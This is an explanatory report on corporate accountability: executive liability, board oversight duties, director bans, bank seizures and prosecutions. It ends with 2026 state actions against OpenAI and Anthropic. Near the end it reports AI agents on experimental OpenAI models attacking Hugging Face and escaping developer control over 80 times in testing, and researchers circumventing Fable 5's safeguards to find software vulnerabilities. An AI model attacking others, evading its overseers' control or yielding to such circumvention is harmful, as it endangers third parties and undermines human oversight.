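The state can punish directors and officers in ways it cannot punish a company, such as by imprisoning them. Directors make up the board, which makes a company's main decisions and supervises the officers, the executives who run it from day to day. A court can punish them for crimes they committed, and sometimes for crimes they only failed to prevent. Shareholders can sue them for ignoring signs that the company was breaking the law, and the state can ban them from running companies.

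Personal penalties get around the limit in Shavell's model, because someone with no savings can still go to prison. Suppose an executive at the chemical company with a 10% risk of a leak will earn a $100,000 bonus by leaving out the safety system, and would pay $2 million to stay out of prison. If she has a 25% chance of being convicted after a leak, her expected loss is 10% × 25% × $2 million, or $50,000, so she takes the bonus. If the chance is 60%, her expected loss is $120,000, so she installs the system. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often the state can convict the individuals responsible.

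### Their own crimes

Limited liability does not protect people who commit crimes, even on the company's orders. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant did the act, ordered it or helped with it, and had whatever state of mind the offence requires.

After the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, a jury convicted the company's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules but acquitted him of more serious charges. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum for the conspiracy conviction.

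In 2015 investigators linked products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, to a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Prosecutors accused Paul Kruse, the company's former chief executive, of conspiring to hide the contamination from customers, but in 2022 the jury could not agree on a verdict.

### Offences without intent

Kruse then pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, putting contaminated food on the market, and paid a $100,000 fine. The government can convict an executive of that offence without proving that the executive intended the violation or knew about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

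The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled drugs. A jury acquitted the company but convicted him, and in 1943 the Court upheld the conviction. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him, and found signs of them again two months later. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. In 1975 the Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250.

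Under *Park*, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* says executives can face charges "merely based on their role in the business". This seems harsh on an executive who delegated carefully, but the Court reasoned that he can find out what is happening in his warehouse and the people who eat the food cannot.

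The doctrine applies mainly to food and drugs, and a first offence carries at most a year in prison. According to Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses*, prosecutors have used it regularly over the past decade, including after fatal outbreaks of food poisoning. Iowa egg producers Jack DeCoster and his son Peter each received three months in prison after their eggs made thousands of people ill, although the government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated.

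### The duty to oversee

Shareholders can also sue directors for letting a company break the law. The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages. The board normally decides whether to sue, and a shareholder can take over that decision only by showing that the directors cannot make it fairly, for example because most of them could be liable themselves.

The duty goes back to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about the company's operations, and to act on what they learn from it. Only sustained or systematic failures make them liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*. A shareholder has to prove not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were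 not doing their job.

Blue Bell's shareholders sued its board, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet its board had no committee responsible for food safety and did not regularly discuss it. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) explains that later judges took the case to mean that a court can infer bad faith if directors made no attempt to monitor a legal risk that could destroy the business.

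In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to the part of the company they run. Shareholders had accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring reports of sexual harassment. But the court soon dismissed the claims against the company's directors, and the claim against the human resources head then failed because those directors were entitled to decide whether McDonald's should sue him.

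Bankruptcy removes that obstacle because the board no longer controls the company's claims. In September 2025 a court let an administrator acting for the creditors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, pursue oversight claims against former directors and officers. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) calls such a direct action rare.

#### How often these suits succeed

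Virtually no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss between 1996 and 2019, Legal Dive reports. In the roughly three years after *Marchand*, judges refused to dismiss in four of nine rulings, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*. That is a large change, but a claim that survives dismissal can still fail. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman 2025) examined every Delaware decision on the duty of oversight and concluded that the duty has changed what boards do far more than it has made directors liable.

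Blue Bell's case was the first to go through a full trial, which ended in March 2026, more than ten years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony that the company had found possible listeria in 2011 and that its chief executive had stopped further tests and sold the ice cream. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win. The judge appears not to have ruled yet.

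Boeing's directors have faced two such suits. The first followed crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft that killed 346 people. The directors settled it for $237 million, the largest settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware, according to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*. Boeing also improved its safety controls and gave the board more information. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case in 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

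The two outcomes are consistent because liability depends on whether directors tried to oversee the company, not on whether they succeeded. This rule gives a negligent board a good reason to set up a reporting system. Once the system exists, directors have much less to fear from this kind of lawsuit, even if the next accident shows that the system was inadequate.

### Banning directors

In Britain, the government can have a director disqualified without proving a crime. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban someone from running companies for 2 to 15 years if their conduct at an insolvent or dissolved company makes them unfit. Many directors accept a ban without a hearing. Anyone who breaks a ban commits an offence and can become personally liable for the debts of a company they ran while banned.

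In Britain, the Insolvency Service's work led to the disqualification of 1,158 directors in the year to March 2026, up from 1,037 the year before (Mather 2026, *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us*). The bans averaged 8.1 years. The total was steady at 1,200 to 1,300 a year before the pandemic and fell to 802 in 2021/22 (Tudor 2022, *Insolvency Service Enforcement Outcomes 2021/22*).

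This makes disqualification far more common than winding up in the public interest. But there is still less than one ban for every 4,000 registered companies, and most bans are for abuse of pandemic support schemes. The Insolvency Service recorded such abuse in 773 cases, about three-quarters of all cases involving insolvent or dissolved companies. Its criminal investigations led to 77 convictions.

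These cases occasionally involve large companies. The construction group Carillion collapsed in January 2018, and in 2023 three of its former executives accepted bans of between 8 and 12½ years. They had been free to run other companies for the more than five years in between. The government dropped its case against five non-executive directors.

US courts can bar people from the boards of public companies in securities fraud cases. They can also bar someone from paid work for a particular organization, as one did with Wayne LaPierre and the NRA. The US has no general equivalent of the British ban.

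### Why directors seldom pay

Several legal protections limit directors' personal liability for bad decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and for a rational business purpose. The duty of oversight leaves most of this protection in place, because it concerns breaches of law. Skadden's *Caremark Developments* (2024) quotes a judge who refused to extend the duty to ordinary commercial risks because "[b]usiness risks are shades of gray". Shareholder suits are therefore unlikely to succeed against a board that knowingly takes a terrible but lawful risk with other people's safety.

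A charter can also contain an exculpation clause. Delaware has allowed these since 1986, and they prevent shareholders from recovering damages from directors for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware extended a narrower version to officers in 2022. These clauses are one reason oversight suits depend on whether directors acted in bad faith. Law360's *Pot Co. Dismissal Fight In Del. Turns On Director Releases* reports that directors of Parallel, a cannabis company, granted themselves further releases from liability, and that their lawyers argued the releases gave the directors no meaningful benefit beyond what the charter already provided.

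If someone sues the directors, the company usually pays their legal costs (indemnification). Delaware does not let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe to the company itself, but it lets the company buy insurance that covers those damages. Insurers paid Boeing's $237 million settlement. Blue Bell's directors went to trial without such insurance, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) contrasts them with the many boards whose insurers have paid to settle similar claims.

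In a search covering 1980 to 2005, the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in which outside directors of US public companies, those with no job at the company, had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Insurers could in theory replace the lost deterrent by charging badly run companies more. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers did little to monitor the boards they covered, the weakness Shavell warned about.

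Directors and officers cannot buy insurance against a prison sentence or pay someone else to serve a disqualification. A disqualified director may, however, find a relative willing to act as director on paper.

### When no one person knew enough

Large organizations also divide up knowledge. An engineer may know that a part has changed, a lawyer that customers are suing, and a manager that a repair would be expensive, while nobody connects these facts. General Motors paid $900 million in 2015 over a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths, and prosecutors charged none of its employees. American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to convict a company, but they cannot convict a person this way.

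Woll (2021) adds that prosecutors must understand a firm's business and internal organization before they can connect misconduct to an individual. An executive who suspects something illegal also has a reason not to ask, since the answer could be evidence against her. The *Park* doctrine removes that incentive, because ignorance is no defence.

Britain tried another solution after the financial crisis of 2008. Decisions by committee had made it hard to establish who was responsible for a bank's failings, and a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, banks have had to tell regulators in advance which executive is responsible for each major part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban the executive if the bank breaks a rule in that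 area and they prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. The regulator did not need to show that he had intended harm or known the new system would fail.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

A company can commit a crime only through the people who work for it, so every corporate crime should in principle involve at least one guilty person. Yet in most cases prosecutors charge no individuals. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett 2020) examined 497 agreements from 2001 to 2018 in which US companies avoided conviction, usually by paying a penalty and promising to reform. Prosecutors charged individuals in 134 of these cases, or 27%. The rate was similar, at 28%, when they prosecuted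 public companies.

Prosecutors charged 447 people in connection with the agreements, including 34 chief executives, most of whom had already left the job. They charged no individuals in some of the largest cases, including that of HSBC, which paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and other violations.

The Justice Department tried to change this in 2015. Under a policy named after Sally Yates, then its deputy head, a company could get credit for cooperating only if it identified everyone involved in the misconduct. Garrett found that the rate did not rise afterwards. It fell at first, mainly because dozens of small Swiss banks settled tax cases in 2015 without any charges against individuals, and was back to 32% in 2017 and 2018. Rod Rosenstein, who relaxed the policy in 2018, admitted that prosecutors had not always followed it because doing so would have delayed settlements.

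Comparable figures for later years are hard to find. Bloomberg Law's *More Corporate Guilty Pleas Coming Soon, Says US Criminal Chief* reports that an official told senators the department's Criminal Division prosecuted individuals in most of its 12 corporate cases in 2023. The division charged more than 290 people that year, but only 30 of them were executives. In 2025 its Fraud Section charged 265 defendants, according to the Justice Department. JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review* reports that the section also reached 12 settlements with companies that year. Those totals don't show how many of the settled cases also led to charges against individuals.

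Price fixing is an exception. The Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) lists 91 companies and 275 people charged in antitrust cases from 2016 to 2025, or about three people for every company. Rivals who fix prices have to talk to each other, so the people who made the deal are usually identifiable. The department also offers leniency to the first conspirator to confess, which gives each one a reason to name the others.

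### US policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump made prosecutions under *Park* less likely in May 2025 with an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. It declared that offences requiring no guilty state of mind are "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil penalties instead. The order deals mainly with crimes created by regulations, so it may not fully apply to the food and drug offence, which Congress created by statute. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at Regulatory Overcriminalization* says the order could weaken the doctrine, though probably less in heavily regulated industries, where officials can presume that executives know the rules.

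In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, covering all cases except antitrust. Under the policy, prosecutors will normally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem. Officials presented this as a way to reach "culpable individuals" quickly, since the company hands over the evidence.

That is a sensible trade if prosecutors then charge those individuals. But a Wall Street Journal analysis, reported by Common Dreams, found that the department had recently declined to charge Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories even though prosecutors thought executives or managers were involved. The department charged no individuals in those cases either. Three cases do not establish a pattern, and investigations take years, so it is too early to measure the new policy's effect. If prosecutors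 spare the company and then cannot convict the individuals, nobody will face a criminal penalty.

### Does personal exposure change conduct?

The best evidence may come from nineteenth-century New England banks, which Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). A banker's creditors could once take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in similar positions could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

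Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep renewing bad loans. They also lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was greatest where the wife came from a relatively wealthy family, as one would expect if protecting her property was the cause. The study covers only financial liability at small local banks, not prison sentences or multinationals, but its design makes it much easier to separate the effect of liability from other influences on a company.

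Evidence on the Senior Managers Regime is more recent but weaker. In an interview study described by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024), several interviewees said the regime had made managers more conscientious and improved their records of decisions. Others complained that it encouraged managers to consult lawyers and avoid risk for fear of personal liability. Both groups thought it had changed behaviour, but interviewees had reasons to defend or criticize the regime, and better records do not necessarily mean that managers made better decisions.

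*Corporate Crime and Punishment*, in the *Texas Law Review*, examines a period of about a decade in which the United States became less likely to prosecute companies or hold individuals criminally liable, while fines on companies grew. Because nobody measures corporate crime directly, the study used indirect measures, including banks' reports of suspicious transactions and tips from whistleblowers, and found that they had risen. The rise fits the idea that fines are a poor substitute for personal liability. But people may have become more willing to report misconduct, and the study has no comparison group of companies whose executives' risk of criminal liability did not fall.

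Mild personal penalties may achieve little, as the case of Purdue Pharma shows. In 2007 three of its executives pleaded guilty as responsible officers over misleading claims about the painkiller OxyContin, and none went to prison. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to new charges over its efforts to sell the drug. NCJA's *Senators Ask if DOJ Is Too Soft on Corporate Criminals* notes that prosecutors charged no member of the Sackler family, which owned the company.

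Personal liability probably makes managers more careful when they have a lot to lose and a real chance of losing it. The evidence that imprisonment deters corporate crime is weaker, partly because so few executives go to prison.

### People who can refuse

Dissolution and veil piercing usually begin after the harm, but personal liability can prevent it, because a company needs people to carry out its decisions. A board that wants to dump chemicals needs a manager to give the order, a worker to open the valve and someone to falsify the records. Each of them could go to prison for taking part, and can instead refuse, resign or call a regulator. The argument that the state can control a misaligned corporation depends more on these people than on the power to revoke a charter.

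People often go along with crimes. Volkswagen's engineers built software that cheated emissions tests and kept it in use for years, and one of them, James Liang, was sentenced to 40 months in a US prison. Employees may fear losing their jobs next month more than a trial years later, or may not understand what their part of the work is for. But a plan that needs dozens of people is riskier for the company than one that needs two, because any of them might talk.

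The threat of prison works only on someone who fears it, understands enough of a harmful plan to object and has a job the plan depends on. A company weakens this threat whenever it automates such a job, even if only to save money, and a company run entirely by AI might have no such person.

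## Licences, seizures and prosecutions

Without revoking a company's charter, a state can stop it by taking away something else it needs, such as a licence, control of its assets or permission to sell a product. Some of these powers work within hours, whereas prosecution takes years and usually leaves the company in business.

### Acting before a hearing

Airlines, hospitals, restaurants and many other businesses need a licence as well as a charter. Many US states let an agency suspend a licence immediately in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. Federal regulators have similar powers. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing jets the day after a panel blew out of one.

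The Constitution normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed an exception for emergencies. City inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and the warehouse demanded a hearing first. The Court held that the city could destroy the poultry without a prior hearing, and that the owner could sue afterwards if the poultry had been sound.

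Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding whether the government must hold a hearing before it acts have weighed what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and how much the delay would burden the government. A dealer can recover the price of 47 barrels of poultry seized by mistake, but it is harder to compensate a company whose customers leave during a shutdown and never return.

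### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets. On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. On Thursday its customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank ended the day about $958 million short of cash. It expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday. Federal Reserve staff tried to help the bank borrow overnight, but it could not provide enough collateral in time.

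On Friday morning California's banking regulator took possession of the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. Neither agency needed a court's permission. The FDIC immediately acquired the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It removed the senior managers and offered other employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay.

On Sunday evening, the government announced that it would protect every deposit, including those above the insurance limit of $250,000. The branches opened on Monday under a temporary bank that the FDIC controlled, and two weeks later First Citizens Bank bought most of the business. The failed bank's parent company kept its Delaware charter, filed for bankruptcy and later sued the FDIC over about $1.9 billion it had on deposit.

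Regulators could do this in a weekend partly because they already had the bank's records. Banks file detailed accounts every quarter, and examiners can inspect their books at any time. But this access did not prevent the failure. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against the bank, and it concluded in its own review that supervisors had been too slow to force changes.

Seizures of this kind are far more common than charter revocations for misconduct. About 570 insured US banks failed between 2001 and 2025, 465 of them from 2008 to 2012. Nearly all were short of capital or cash, sometimes because of fraud. Kansas, for example, closed Heartland Tri-State Bank in July 2023 after its chief executive sent $47 million of the bank's money to cryptocurrency scammers.

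The Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a California savings association without a prior hearing in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson called this a "drastic procedure" but thought it impossible to preserve a bank's credit during an investigation. A national bank (one with a federal charter) has 30 days to ask a court to remove a receiver, who may have sold the business by then.

### TD Bank

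Regulators have been much slower to close a solvent bank that breaks the law. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten or so largest US banks, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors found that for over six years the bank had not automatically monitored 92% of its transactions by volume. TD and its US parent agreed to pay about $3 billion, and the bank kept its charter.

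A 1992 federal law lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, end a bank's charter after certain convictions. If a court convicts a bank under the main money-laundering statutes, the Comptroller must announce an intention to end the charter and schedule a hearing. If a court convicts it of failing to report cash transactions or similar offences, the Comptroller may take the same steps but does not have to.

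The Comptroller then considers whether senior managers knew about the crime, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose banking services. Even after the most serious convictions, the law requires a hearing but not the termination of the bank's charter, and no bank appears to have lost its charter this way.

TD pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy statute, so the mandatory procedure apparently did not apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused prosecutors of structuring the deal to spare the bank. The Comptroller instead barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond their combined assets of $434 billion, and can make them shrink if they fail to reform. A limit on growth costs shareholders money until the problem is fixed, and it does not cut off millions of customers. For a bank that can be reformed, it is probably a better penalty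 than termination, but TD's limit came about ten years after the misconduct began.

### Prosecuting the company

In the United States a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors often settle such cases through a deferred prosecution agreement. They file charges but suspend them, typically for about three years, while the company pays a penalty and carries out reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. They drop the charges if the company complies. In Britain a judge must find the terms fair and in the interests of justice, while American judges have much less power to reject an agreement.

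Boeing's case shows how hard such an agreement can be to enforce. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, over a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX. Prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that it had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal, and in 2025 the Justice Department reached a new settlement that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, so Boeing was not convicted.

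#### Arthur Andersen

The case of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, is a major reason for prosecutors' caution. The firm's employees shredded documents about Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had audited, as regulators began to investigate. A grand jury indicted the firm in March 2002, and a trial jury convicted it of obstruction in June.

Securities rules bar a convicted felon from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Clients had started leaving long before the verdict. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

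In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested whether Andersen's fate was typical. He traced what happened to all of the publicly traded companies, about fifty, convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010, and found none that failed because of its conviction.

This is good evidence that a large company can usually survive a conviction, but not that every company can, because prosecutors may have offered deferred prosecution to the ones most likely to collapse. Andersen was unusually vulnerable, since its business depended on a reputation for honesty and it needed a licence that a felon could not hold. Drug makers also depend on the state, because a conviction can exclude them from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. In 2009 a Pfizer subsidiary, rather than Pfizer itself, pleaded guilty to illegal marketing, which let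 Pfizer keep selling to the programme.

#### Taking everything a criminal company owns

Federal sentencing rules provide for something close to a corporate death penalty. Under section 8C1.1 of the Sentencing Guidelines, a judge who finds that an organization operated "primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means" should set a fine large enough to take all its net assets after innocent creditors are paid, up to the legal maximum for the offence. A fine that took all the net assets would leave the company with its charter but nothing to run a business with. The official commentary gives the example of a hazardous waste business that has no lawful way to dispose of the waste.

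Federal courts sentenced nearly 5,000 organizations between 1992 and 2021. They seem to have applied section 8C1.1 to very few of them, though an exact total is hard to find. Prosecutors can also confiscate criminal proceeds through forfeiture, which may make the rule unnecessary. The rule does not cover a company like TD, whose crimes were a small part of a mostly lawful business.

### The conditions on OpenAI

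OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to end that control. It needed to restructure to raise money, and the investment group SoftBank had made part of a $30 billion investment depend on the restructuring. This need gave state officials leverage over a company they could not easily have closed.

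Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization plan on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets held in his state, conducted his own review. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both attorneys general said they would not object to the revised plan.

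OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new business, a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board.

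The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the state a continuing role. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the business's mission or control, or before either entity moves its headquarters out of California. Senior managers must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The state can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The notice requirement gives the public some protection that an ordinary purpose clause does not.

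The power to halt a release belongs to OpenAI's directors. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners a year later, accepted that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control. OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board about six weeks before the deadline for adding another independent member. Nine of the eleven directors still sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business.

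#### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

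The suit invokes California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Neither attorney general appears to have sued to enforce the 2025 conditions. The power to halt releases would not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. However, the safety committee also oversees how the company develops them.

The quarterly meetings gave California much less information than an examiner gets about a bank. Four months after the attack, the state was still trying to find out how many similar incidents had occurred.

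### The June 2026 export-control order

The federal government has moved faster. By October 2026 it had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system for AI models, though it had not published the framework behind it. Its power was clearest in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was available to the public. Amazon researchers got around some of those safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report.

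At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without public rulemaking or a hearing. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Wilful violations of export controls can be punished by up to 20 years in prison, so managers had a strong reason to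 obey even if they doubted the order was legal.

#### Was it justified?

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

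Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could also produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government had published no evidence against it. No independent body had assessed the two accounts before the models went offline.

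The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see a model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Export rules have not usually treated access to a remote computer service as a transfer of the technology behind it. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

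The government could argue that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein found this at least plausible. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right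 to reimpose the controls.

The order also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An executive order of 2 June had described the government's review of new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

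### What speed requires

When regulators seized Silicon Valley Bank, examiners knew its finances, regulators could take possession without a judge, and the bank relied on the government for deposit insurance and emergency loans. California had no such supervision of OpenAI and no authority to act before a hearing, so it had to demand information after the attack and then ask a court for an injunction.

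The Commerce Department had authority and leverage but knew less about the models than bank examiners know about a bank. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its release, but they relied on Anthropic's cooperation, and the report that prompted the order came from Amazon. Regular inspection would have let officials compare Fable with other models before they acted, though it would not have settled every disagreement about the danger.

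Speed also depended on Anthropic keeping the models on computers it controlled, so that it could withdraw them worldwide in an evening. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer cannot recall the copies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

### The cost in due process

If a government uses an emergency power by mistake, it harms the company and its customers until someone corrects the mistake. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for 19 days. The order also covered foreign employees whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

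Mistaken export-control decisions are harder to correct because Congress exempted such decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. A legal technology company made similar arguments in a suit filed on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell an emergency from favouritism or revenge. The Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, since officials had received a specific warning, but outsiders could not compare Anthropic's treatment with a published standard. The legal group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework for reviewing models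 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

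Congress could model such a law on the emergency orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side. These normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. If the same limit had applied to the June order, the government could still have taken Fable offline that Friday evening, but it would have had to justify the order to a judge by 26 June. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, though they would need technical advice to decide whether a model was dangerous.

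## Moving, restructuring and starting again

When a court dissolves a company, its owners may be able to carry on the same business through another. Owners can also move a company to a state whose law they prefer, or split it so that one company holds the debts and another holds the valuable assets. The American sugar and oil trusts regrouped after losing in state courts in the 1890s, and both kept most of their power for years.

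### The sugar trust

In 1887 the owners of 17 sugar refining companies put them under common control. Corporations at the time usually had no power to own shares in each other, so the shareholders gave their shares to a board of eleven trustees. In return they received certificates that paid them part of the combined profits. The board chose the companies' directors and decided how much sugar each company would refine.

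New York's attorney general sued one member, the North River Sugar Refining Company. In January 1889 a judge ordered its charter forfeited, and *American Trade Trusts*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, called the ruling a "death blow" to the trusts. The state's highest court upheld the ruling in June 1890. North River argued that its shareholders had only sold their own property and that the company itself had done nothing. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*, Judge Finch replied that this was trying "to separate in our thought the soul from the body". The shareholders had voted unanimously to join, and the company's secretary had signed the agreement on its behalf.

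The judgment hardly changed the sugar business. North River had already stopped refining, on the board's orders, and the other refineries kept working. But the trust was now in legal danger, and that November a judge in Brooklyn decided to put its property under the control of receivers.

The sugar trust's owners found a safer structure in New Jersey, which had recently begun to let corporations hold shares in other corporations. In January 1891 they formed the American Sugar Refining Company there and exchanged their trust certificates for its stock, and the receivers returned the trust's books. The refineries had the same owners as before, but they now belonged to a single corporation with a clear right to hold them.

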